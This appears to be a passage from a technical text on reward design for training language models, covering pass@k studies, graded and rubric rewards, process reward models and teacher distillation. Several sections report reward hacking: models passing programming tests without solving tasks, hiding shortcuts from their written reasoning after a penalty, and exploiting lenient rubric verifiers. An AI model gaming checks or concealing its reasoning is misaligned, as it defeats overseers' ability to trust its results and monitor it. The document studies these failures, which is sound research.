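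Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model almost certainly solves the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its average is about 96%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

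Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on tests of mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The original models could already produce the trained models' solutions with reasonable probability. Six learning algorithms gave similar results.

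A model can reach a correct number by bad reasoning, and more attempts make this more likely. The researchers therefore read solutions to the hardest grade-school problems the models had solved. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of its 25. Lucky guesses are very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass all its tests.

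This is good evidence that the training available in early 2025 often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. But it doesn't settle what should count as a new ability. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, a program choosing tokens at random would write any correct solution if it had enough attempts. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts the test allows. Someone who can make only one attempt may reasonably regard a rise in the success rate from 1% to 90% as a new ability.

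Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to extend the range deliberately. They worked in three rounds, each with three steps:

1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, which shows which problems it solves easily, rarely or never.
2. A stronger model writes solutions to 10 problems that the first model rarely solves and 10 that it just fails to solve, and the first model learns to imitate them.
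3. The model trains with GRPO on a selection of problems that includes the hardest ones but leaves enough solvable ones to learn from.

Across five models and three mathematics tests, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points, while the new method raised it by 9.8 points over the original models. Models trained with the new method therefore solved more problems within the same number of attempts, but they had help from a teacher. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' earlier finding that imitating a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what models could solve.

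### When success is close to zero

Clay and colleagues changed the starting success rate directly in their film-quotation task. For each of four models, they trained the original version and a version first fine-tuned on the quotation. Both earned a reward only for producing the exact line. The table gives the probability of producing it, estimated from 10,000 samples.

| Model | Original, before | Original, after | Fine-tuned, before | Fine-tuned, after |
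|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

The starting rate mattered more than model size. The original Qwen3-8B was the largest of the four but never produced the line, so it had nothing to learn from. The smallest model learned the line well once it started at 8%. Even the original Qwen2-7B, which started at 3.5%, made no visible progress for about 40 steps.

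Graded rewards did much better on rare behaviour, both in this task and on the single AIME problem the researchers used. They conclude that the limit found by Yue and colleagues comes from sparse rewards, not reinforcement learning itself. As evidence, they report that the model trained with partial credit combined separate steps into valid solutions that differed from the reference solution.

However, the model solved the AIME problem about 4% of the time before training, so it would almost certainly have solved it at least once in 256 attempts, and pass@256 would have counted it as solvable. The quotation, with a starting rate of 0.48%, had about a 71% chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts. When Clay and colleagues suppressed the correct answer to the AIME problem, neither kind of reward brought it back. Their experiments show that a good graded reward can make rare successes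 common, but are weaker evidence that it can produce a success the model could not already reach.

### Grading answers within limits set by a checker

A reward model's scores can distinguish between wrong answers, but they may also rank a persuasive wrong answer above a correct one. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) present HERO, a method that combines these scores with a checker so that a wrong answer cannot outscore a correct one when the checker is right.

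They first compared checkers with a reward model on 750 answers to problems whose answers are hard to compare automatically. The strictest rule-based checker accepted almost no wrong answers but only 10.1% of the correct ones. The best checker accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and no wrong ones. Many of the mistakes came from differences in format, such as a correct list in an unexpected order. With a lenient pass mark, the reward model accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

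HERO separates the answers to a prompt into those that the checker accepts and those that it rejects. Within each set, it rescales the reward model's scores to a number $u$ between 0 for the lowest and 1 for the highest. The reward is then

$$\hat r=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha u & \text{if the checker rejects the answer}\\ 1-\beta+2\beta u & \text{if the checker accepts it}\end{cases}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the reward model can change an answer's score. If both are 0.05, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05, while accepted ones score between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model can reorder the answers in each set but cannot move a rejected answer above an accepted one. HERO also gives prompts up to twice the normal weight when the reward model's scores on them vary widely.

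Tao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 2,000 problems at a time. The table shows its average accuracy on four tests with easily checked answers and on two with hard-to-check answers. GPT-4o marked the hard-to-check answers by comparing them with reference answers.

| Training problems | Reward | Easily checked tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 48.2% | 47.1% |
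| Easily checked | Reward model | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Easily checked | Checker | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Easily checked | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Hard to check | Checker | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% |

HERO scored highest in every comparison. When the training problems were hard to check, training with the checker alone left the model slightly worse on easily checked tests than it was before reinforcement learning. HERO's advantage over the reward model was small in that case, and a little uncertain, because the reward model's reported scores on the four easily checked tests are identical to those for a third, mixed set of training problems. One of the two sets of scores may be a copying error.

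Grading the rejected answers mattered more than grading the accepted ones, which fits the idea that the method helps by making failures informative. Using a reward model ten times as large did not clearly improve the results.

The checker limits the reward model's influence only when a group contains both accepted and rejected answers. If the checker rejects every answer, the reward model's scores alone determine which failures training encourages. GRPO's usual rescaling would turn even rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 into full-sized advantages. A reward model that gives higher scores to the wrong kind of failure could therefore still mislead training on the hardest problems.

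### Training a teacher first

A weak model can also learn from a stronger model that was trained with the sparse reward. Guo and colleagues compared this with training the weak model directly. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The same model reached 72.6% when it instead imitated about 800,000 examples that the researchers had prepared with DeepSeek-R1.

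Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, studied where best to use a limited supply of problems with checkable answers. To improve a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they first trained an 8-billion-parameter teacher with GRPO instead of training the small model directly. The small model then learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, at first on text written by the teacher and later on its own text.

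In the second stage, each token that the student writes receives the reward

$$\beta\,\big(\log p_{\text{teacher}}-\log p_{\text{student}}\big)$$

Here $p_{\text{teacher}}$ and $p_{\text{student}}$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the current student give to that token after the text so far, and $\beta$ sets the scale. With $\beta=1$, a token scores about +1.4 if the teacher gives it a probability of 0.4 and the student 0.1, and about −3.9 if the teacher gives it 0.01 and the student 0.5. The student gets a separate score for every token, even if its final answer is wrong, and nobody has to label the individual steps.

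| How the small model learned | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, with GRPO | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| From a teacher without GRPO training | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| From a teacher with GRPO training | 79.3% | 25.2% |

The detailed scores helped only when the teacher had learned from the sparse reward, even when the teacher was larger. With Llama models, a student scored 55.4% on MATH after learning from a 70-billion-parameter teacher that had not been trained with GRPO, and 62.1% after learning from the same teacher with GRPO training. Training the student directly with GRPO gave 59.8%.

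Both stages of teaching improved the small model's score on MATH. It scored 77.6% without the first stage, probably because it rarely wrote the kinds of text that the teacher favoured, and 76.0% without the second, because it never received corrections on its own text.

In another experiment, Sang and colleagues used half the problems for teaching and the other half for GRPO on the small model. Teaching alone brought the small model to 75.4% on MATH, and GRPO on the new problems then raised it to 78.5%. Extra training on the old problems had almost no effect. The small model could therefore benefit from the sparse reward once it had learned from the teacher. These comparisons hold the supply of problems fixed, but training a larger teacher takes more computation. Direct training may still make sense when problems are plentiful.

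### A case where the sparse reward did better

Chen and colleagues found that a graded reward could make a model worse. Their system answers questions about a database by first selecting the columns it predicts the query will need, then writing an SQL query that uses only those columns. One language model with 8 billion parameters does both steps. The query earns a reward only if it returns the correct result.

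For the column selection, the researchers compared two rewards. They kept a record of the sets of columns that successful queries had used. The sparse reward was given only for selecting exactly the set that had succeeded most often. The graded reward for a selection $C$ was

$$\max_S\frac{|C\cap S|}{|S|}-0.5\,\frac{|C\setminus U|}{|C|}$$

where $S$ is any set in the record and $U$ contains every column that appears in the record. The first term rewards covering a successful set, and the second penalises columns that no successful query has used.

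Before reinforcement learning, the model answered 63.6% of questions correctly on BIRD, a standard test for this task. Training with the sparse reward raised this to 65.3%, while the graded reward lowered it to 62.1%. The gap between the two rewards is about 49 of the 1,534 questions. Column selection improved by 2.7 points with the sparse reward and 0.8 points with the graded one.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the graded reward encouraged reasonable but incomplete selections. If a successful query needs three columns, selecting two of them earns 0.67, although the model may be unable to write a correct query without the third. The formula also gives a full score for selecting every column in the record, including any the query doesn't need.

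The graded reward for column selection may also have interfered with learning to write queries. It produced differences in score more often than the sparse reward did, and its gradients were about twice as large as those for writing queries through much of training. Since both tasks used the same parameters, column selection could dominate the updates.

The conditions in this experiment favoured the sparse reward. The model had already learned both tasks from examples, and the researchers had removed questions that it almost always or almost never answered correctly. The result also comes from one model and one design of graded reward, so it is a reason to be cautious about giving partial credit for an intermediate task, but it doesn't show that sparse rewards are better in general.

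### Passing the check without doing the task

A checked result is still a proxy for what the designers want. A mathematics checker usually tests only the final answer, so it rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound solution. Yue and colleagues read a trained model's solutions to six very hard AIME problems it had answered correctly, and found a valid solution for only four.

In programming, a model can pass the tests with code that works only for the tested inputs. Guo and colleagues tried to make this harder by generating varied test cases, removing invalid ones and keeping those that exposed errors in incorrect programs. Better tests catch more faulty code, but they may not stop an AI agent that can interfere with the tests, for example by ending the test run early in a way that the checker records as a success. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that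 learned to pass programming tests without solving the tasks.

This problem can be worst on tasks that a model rarely solves. Suppose it finds an honest solution once in 1,000 attempts but passes the tests with a trick once in 50. Both earn the same reward, so about 20 of every 21 reinforced successes are tricks, and raising the success rate would mostly teach the model to cheat.

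## Scoring each step of a mathematical solution

Suppose a shirt costs 40 dollars after a 20% discount, and a language model has to find the original price. It correctly writes $0.8p=40$, but then multiplies 40 by 0.8 instead of dividing, and answers 32 dollars rather than 50. If the reward depends only on the final answer, GRPO penalizes the correct equation as much as the wrong multiplication.

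*Credit assignment* means working out which parts of an attempt deserve credit or blame. A single final mark assigns credit correctly on average, because correct equations appear more often in solutions that succeed and so gain probability over many attempts. But one attempt gives little information about any one step, so the learner may need a great many attempts to separate the good steps from the bad. Shen and colleagues describe a standard way to reduce this noise by weighting each action only by the rewards that come after it, since an action cannot affect earlier ones. That doesn't help here, because the only reward comes after the last token.

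### Where step scores come from

People can mark each step of a solution. A *process reward model* learns from these marks to judge steps, whereas an *outcome reward model* learns only from whether final answers were right. *MM-PRM* (2025) notes that human marks are high-quality but slow and expensive to collect, especially in subjects that need experts.

Sampled continuations can replace the human markers. A program cuts the solution off after a step, has the model finish it several times, and counts how often the final answer is correct. If two of four continuations succeed, the estimated chance of success from that point is 0.5. Researchers call this a Monte Carlo estimate, and it requires only the known final answer. A *critic*, which is a learned function that predicts the chance of success directly, takes less computation because it needs no continuations, but its errors carry over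 into the step scores.

*LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from the proof checker Lean to train a model that reads proofs written in ordinary language.

A person judges whether a step is correct, while continuations measure how likely this particular model is to reach the right answer from there. A true but useless step may get a good mark from a person and leave the model's chance of success unchanged. A wrong step may barely reduce that chance if the model usually notices and fixes the mistake.

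### The shirt, step by step

Say the model has a 0.5 chance of solving the shirt problem at the start. After it writes the correct equation, the chance rises to 0.75. After the wrong multiplication it drops to 0.25, because the model sometimes checks its work and recovers. Paying each step the change it causes gives

$$0.75-0.5=+0.25\qquad 0.25-0.75=-0.5$$

The reward is positive for the equation step and negative for the multiplication step. When the model then answers 32 dollars, the chance of success falls from 0.25 to 0, so the last reward is −0.25. The three rewards sum to −0.5, which is the final result of 0 minus the starting chance of 0.5. If the model had caught its mistake and answered 50 dollars, the last reward would have been +0.75 and the total +0.5.

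Each step reward is a difference in potential, $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where the potential $\Phi$ is the chance of success and there is no discounting. By the theorem from the bicycle case, these rewards leave the best policies unchanged. A model can't collect extra reward by padding its solution with true but pointless lines, as it could if every correct line earned 1 point.

The learning algorithm still has to decide how much of what happens later to charge to an earlier step. If $\delta_t$ is the reward for step $t$ in this scheme, a common method called generalized advantage estimation gives the step a total credit of

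$$A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The correct equation therefore gets $0.25-0.5\lambda-0.25\lambda^2$. With $\lambda=0$ this is +0.25, the change that the equation itself caused. With $\lambda=1$ it is −0.5, so the equation is back to sharing the blame for the multiplication. Shen and colleagues explain why anyone would still choose a high value. With $\lambda=0$ the credit depends entirely on the estimated chances, and a bad critic biases it. With $\lambda=1$ the credit is noisier, but it rests on what actually happened.

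*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2025) rewards each step according to how much it changes the chance of success. The method measures this change with a "prover", a model that tries to complete the partial solution. A prover that always succeeded would give every step a reward of 0, and so would one that never succeeded. A useful prover therefore succeeds from some partial solutions and fails from others.

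### Two uses of a step score

Researchers can use step scores to choose the best of several finished solutions, or as a reward for training the model that writes them. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind tried both in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using a 70-billion-parameter language model and the grade-school problems of GSM8K.

The annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake the model made. Every step before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. Removing unreliable data left 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

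For selection, the model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and the reward model's scores determined which one to keep. For training with the process reward model, the policy wrote 96 candidates for each step, kept the one with the highest score, and continued until it reached an answer. It then learned to imitate these solutions. With the outcome reward model, it learned to imitate the best of 96 complete solutions instead.

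The table gives results for models that had first learned to imitate human-written solutions. The last column shows what share of the solutions with a correct final answer contained at least one wrong step.

| Further training | How the answer was selected | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| None | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
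| None | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| On correct final answers | Most common answer | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| On outcome model's scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| On process model's scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Most of the improvement came from selection, and training on the scores removed only another one or two percentage points of wrong answers. Human step labels made little difference compared with final-answer labels, and the figures for faulty reasoning are too noisy to distinguish the two. The estimate in the last row ranges from 0.5% to 7.1%, depending on whether both raters or only one had to find a mistake.

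Surprisingly, Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model's predictions agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had been trained on, which helps explain the similarity. Noticing a mistake is presumably a good way to predict a wrong answer, at least on problems this simple. The two models were also not independent, because the researchers had so few human labels that they started the process model from the outcome model's parameters.

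Rewarding only correct final answers worked less well for a policy that had never trained on human-written solutions. Even when an outcome reward model selected its answers, 12.4% of the correct ones had faulty reasoning. Training the policy on that reward model's scores reduced this to 5.5%.

### Eight hundred thousand step labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that the latest reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the reward model had to be wrong about at least one step in each.

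The process reward model, a version of GPT-4, estimated the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. A solution with ten steps at 95% each would score about 60%. By choosing the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the system solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. It beat both an outcome reward model and a vote for the most common answer, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, it got 72.9% right, against 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for the vote.

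The two reward models had learned from quite different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. In place of human labellers, the large process reward model labelled the same sets of solutions both by step and by outcome. Models trained on step labels were better at selecting solutions than models trained on outcome labels, at every amount of data. Both kinds of label carry the same information when a solution is correct, but when it is wrong, the outcome label shows only that there is a mistake, while the step labels also show where it is. In a solution of ten steps, the position provides up to 3.3 extra bits of information.

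All of this evidence is about using step scores to select solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so they did not test what happens when a policy trains against the scores. Choosing the best of 1,860 solutions can expose only the reward model errors that the original policy already triggers, whereas training can make solutions that exploit those errors common. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a process reward model brings back a weakness that checking final answers had removed, because a policy can game a learned judge. Scores from continuations avoid part of this problem, since a program still checks the answer at the end of each one, but generating the continuations takes a lot of computation.

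### What the continuations cost

In November 2026, Singh and colleagues reported 1,668 training runs on six small models to test whether step rewards are worth the compute they use. They gave every method the same budget, measured in both generated tokens and training hours, and fixed their hypotheses and main comparisons in writing before each study.

To compute their Monte-Carlo reward, they cut each solution at five places and sampled four continuations from each cut. A segment's reward was the change in the share of successful continuations, added to the usual GRPO advantage. If the cuts are evenly spaced, a continuation from the first cut is five sixths of a solution long, and one from the last is one sixth. One continuation from every cut adds up to 2.5 solutions, and four from every cut to 10. For each solution it trains on, the model therefore generates and discards the equivalent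 of ten more. That is 10/11 of all tokens, which matches the 91% that Singh and colleagues measured.

After the same number of updates, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was 1.5 percentage points more accurate with the step rewards than with plain GRPO. But with 12.25 million tokens, plain GRPO completed 584 updates, while GRPO with Monte-Carlo step rewards completed only 50. At equal tokens, the model trained with step rewards was 14.3 points less accurate, and a repeat with twelve new random seeds gave a gap of 14.9. The gap at equal training time was smaller, 7.8 points, because continuations are generated in large batches and the model does not train on them.

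Fewer continuations reduced the loss but did not remove it:

| Continuations per cut | Difference from plain GRPO at equal tokens | At equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.3 points | −7.8 points |
| 2 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| 1 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |

Four continuations give only a rough estimate of each step's reward. In the shirt example, the estimated reward for the equation would have a standard deviation of about 0.33, larger than the true value of 0.25. But these errors mostly averaged out over a batch, and the sampling of continuations accounted for only 4% of the average squared size of an update. The main problem was that the step rewards improved each update only a little and made it take about twelve times as much computation.

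Singh and colleagues also tried critics, which generate no extra text. Subtracting the critic's prediction from the final reward beat plain GRPO by 0.7 points when both used the same number of tokens, while rewarding each segment with the change in the prediction made no clear difference. Fitting the critic added almost a quarter to the training time, so both versions scored slightly below plain GRPO when given the same training time.

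A separate experiment gave step rewards a much larger weight and compared runs after equal numbers of updates. Accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. Throughout the decline, the part of the update that only step rewards could supply pointed in almost exactly the right direction, according to an independent estimate. The policy became more random and moved far from its starting point, which suggests that training optimized too strongly for a roughly correct signal.

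### Larger models and longer solutions

These experiments used models of at most 4 billion parameters, and the main figures come from one of them. Three Qwen3 models lost 8 to 10 points at equal token counts, but each was run with only three seeds, and the researchers did not make this comparison for step rewards on the Llama models. The main runs also limited answers to only 380 tokens, which cut off 73% of the model's solutions at the start of training, so every run partly learned to finish in time. When Singh and colleagues raised the limit to 768 tokens, the loss at equal token counts shrank to 6.6 points.

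Some evidence favors scoring each step. Singh and colleagues cite VinePPO, a 2025 method by Kazemnejad and colleagues that samples nine continuations at every step. It outperformed GRPO and matched the best accuracy of PPO, the standard method with a learned critic, in as little as a third of the time. When Singh and colleagues adapted VinePPO to their own setup, it finished 1.1 points behind plain GRPO at equal training time. Their adaptation used different models and training settings and fewer continuations, so it does not refute the original result. But model size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because no version with step rewards beat plain GRPO's average gain in a sweep of 43 runs on a 7-billion-parameter model.

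Longer tasks could make step scores more or less worthwhile. A final mark on a 100-step solution gives very little information about any one step, so step scores have more to add. But sampling four continuations after every step would mean generating the equivalent of about 200 extra solutions for each one used in training. A designer could sample from fewer points, or train a critic once and reuse it, but the credit would be coarser or less reliable. Experiments that stop at 768 tokens cannot show whether the added information outweighs the extra computation.

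### Choosing better problems

Singh and colleagues got a more reliable gain by changing which problems the model practised. Before each update, their program drew 24 problems and predicted the model's chance of solving each one. Each prediction took one pass through the network and no generated text. The model then trained on the six problems with predictions closest to 50%, plus two picked at random.

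With the same number of tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and by 0.8 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. With the same training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. The gains also appeared with new random seeds and on 1,543 problems that no earlier study had used for testing. Picking eight of the 24 problems at random did not produce these gains. The other four models showed no significant gain on the same pool of problems.

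Selecting problems with a success rate near 50% improved accuracy mainly where the model was likely to fail most of the available problems, so that the selection favored easier ones. A prediction based on this pattern held in five of six tests. In the two most direct tests, aiming for a 25% chance of success instead eliminated the gain. Selecting problems near 50% also increased the share of groups with both right and wrong answers, but that increase did not predict where accuracy improved.

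Selecting the problems gave the model an early advantage over plain GRPO. It reached plain GRPO's final accuracy with 78% of the tokens, but doubling the budget for the smaller model reduced its lead from 1.9 points to 0.5. Doubling plain GRPO's learning rate helped the smaller model just as much as selecting the problems did.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Uesato et al. and Lightman et al. both gave a reason besides accuracy to supervise steps. A model rewarded for reasoning that people endorse should be easier to understand, and people may be more likely to notice if it is being deceptive. This works only if the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer.

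*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

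If those features track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while the number of mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The penalty would then have done far more to hide shortcuts than to prevent them. In a comparable run with the reasoning no longer visible, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them.

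A process reward model applied to private reasoning could create the same incentive, because a model loses reward for writing down a doubtful step but not for taking it silently. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

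## Medical and scientific answers scored against written criteria

Someone whose neck hurts from looking down at a phone may ask a chatbot how to improve their posture. Many different replies would be good, so a program can't check the reply against a single known answer. But a doctor could list what a good reply should contain, such as advice on relieving the strain and a warning to seek help if numbness develops. A *rubric* is a list of such criteria, each with a weight. During training, a language model acts as the verifier and marks whether each answer meets each criterion.

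Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn these marks into a reward by dividing the weight of the criteria that an answer meets by the total weight:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. Checking a mathematics answer is the special case with one criterion. With several criteria, two unsatisfactory answers can earn different rewards. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues describe this as partial credit in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*.

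### Two answers about a dose

In one prompt from Gunjal and colleagues' training data, a 65 kg patient has dangerously acidic blood, and the task is to decide how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer is to give only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

Suppose one answer applies the formula to the patient's data and recommends the full 780 mEq without a warning, and another recommends 150 mEq without an explanation. The table applies the weights from the training experiments to the rubric for this prompt.

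| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | 150 mEq, unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | Not met | Not met |
| Shows the calculation, then the lower dose | 0.7 | Not met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
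| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | Not met | Not met |
| Avoids recommending the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The safer answer scores slightly higher under the rubric, but one marking error can reverse the order. The criterion requires both a shown calculation and the lower dose. If the verifier credits the first answer for its calculation alone, that answer's reward rises to 0.45.

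Other rubrics give mistakes a negative weight instead of rewarding their absence. The choice makes no difference for GRPO, because on any one prompt the two versions of the reward differ only by a constant and a scale factor, and GRPO's normalization removes both.

### How much rubrics helped

Gunjal and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts. Stronger language models wrote the rubrics, using a reference answer for each prompt. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the Qwen models' answers. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model on scores from 1 to 10 that GPT-4o-mini gave without a rubric.

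The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher than this baseline on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In this method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score from 1 to 10 instead of using the formula. This worked better than adding up fixed weights, but the score is harder to interpret. Using one general list of criteria for every prompt did poorly because the list missed what each question required.

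A smaller experiment with about 3,500 HealthBench prompts separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| Basis of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall score, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Overall score, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

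Using either a reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and using both added 12. Rubrics written by a model did as well as those written by humans when the model could see a good answer.

HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, so these results partly show that training on rubric scores raises rubric scores. The gain on multiple-choice questions is better evidence of broader improvement, but it was much smaller.

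### The work of writing a rubric

Comparing clips of the simulated backflip took less time than writing a reward formula, which could use only quantities that the simulator measured. A rubric can include qualities that no sensor measures. It also shows what an answer lacks, while a comparison shows only which answer someone preferred.

But each rubric covers only one prompt, whereas a reward model trained on comparisons can also score answers to new prompts. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, or roughly ten per conversation. Gunjal and colleagues' medical data contains about 155,000 criteria, which would have been very expensive to collect from doctors.

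Criteria about common mistakes are particularly hard to write, because the writer has to guess what the model will get wrong. In one test, removing all of them left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the guesses, which a language model made, were too vague to be useful. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the less important ones helped.

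### Credit that stricter judges rejected

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a rising rubric reward means better answers. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, for five passes through the data. Every run used GRPO with the same settings, and runs within each subject differed only in the verifier.

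The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, the model that Gunjal and colleagues used as their judge. The strong verifier was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), all more capable than the verifiers, graded the same answers with the same rubrics but was not used in training. On answers from the untrained model, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak verifier agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors gave credit where the panel gave none.

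Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier now marked as met but had not at the previous check. They then calculated the share of this new credit that all three panel judges rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

For each criterion, $w$ is its weight, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak verifier, showed about the same rise as the smaller model.

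This rate could rise even if the verifier errs no more often than before, because real improvements become rarer. Comparing the two rewards gives clearer evidence of exploitation. In medicine, the reward from the weak verifier kept rising, while the reward calculated from the panel's marks rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36.

HealthBench scores, which a different model graded, show a similar rise and fall:

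| Training step | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak verifier, the model lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200. Overoptimisation curves for learned preference scores show the same rise and fall, although here the criteria were explicit and the verifier was a general-purpose model.

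Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36% of cases, the verifier gave credit when the answer met only part of a requirement with several parts, as in the bicarbonate example. In 35% it gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

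The panel can also be wrong. On separate sets of answers graded by medical and science experts, the strong verifier agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did, while the weak verifier did worse. The panel may therefore have wrongly rejected some of the credit given in the strong-verifier runs. Panel error is a less plausible explanation for the growing gap under the weak verifier.

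Running three expensive judges throughout training is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric, and it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, stopping training at that point would have lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping when the training reward peaked.

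### What the rubric left out

A verifier can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a bad answer if the rubric omits something important. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the capital would give this answer full marks. A criterion can also be too loose, for example if it requires a definition of convergence but doesn't specify what the definition must say.

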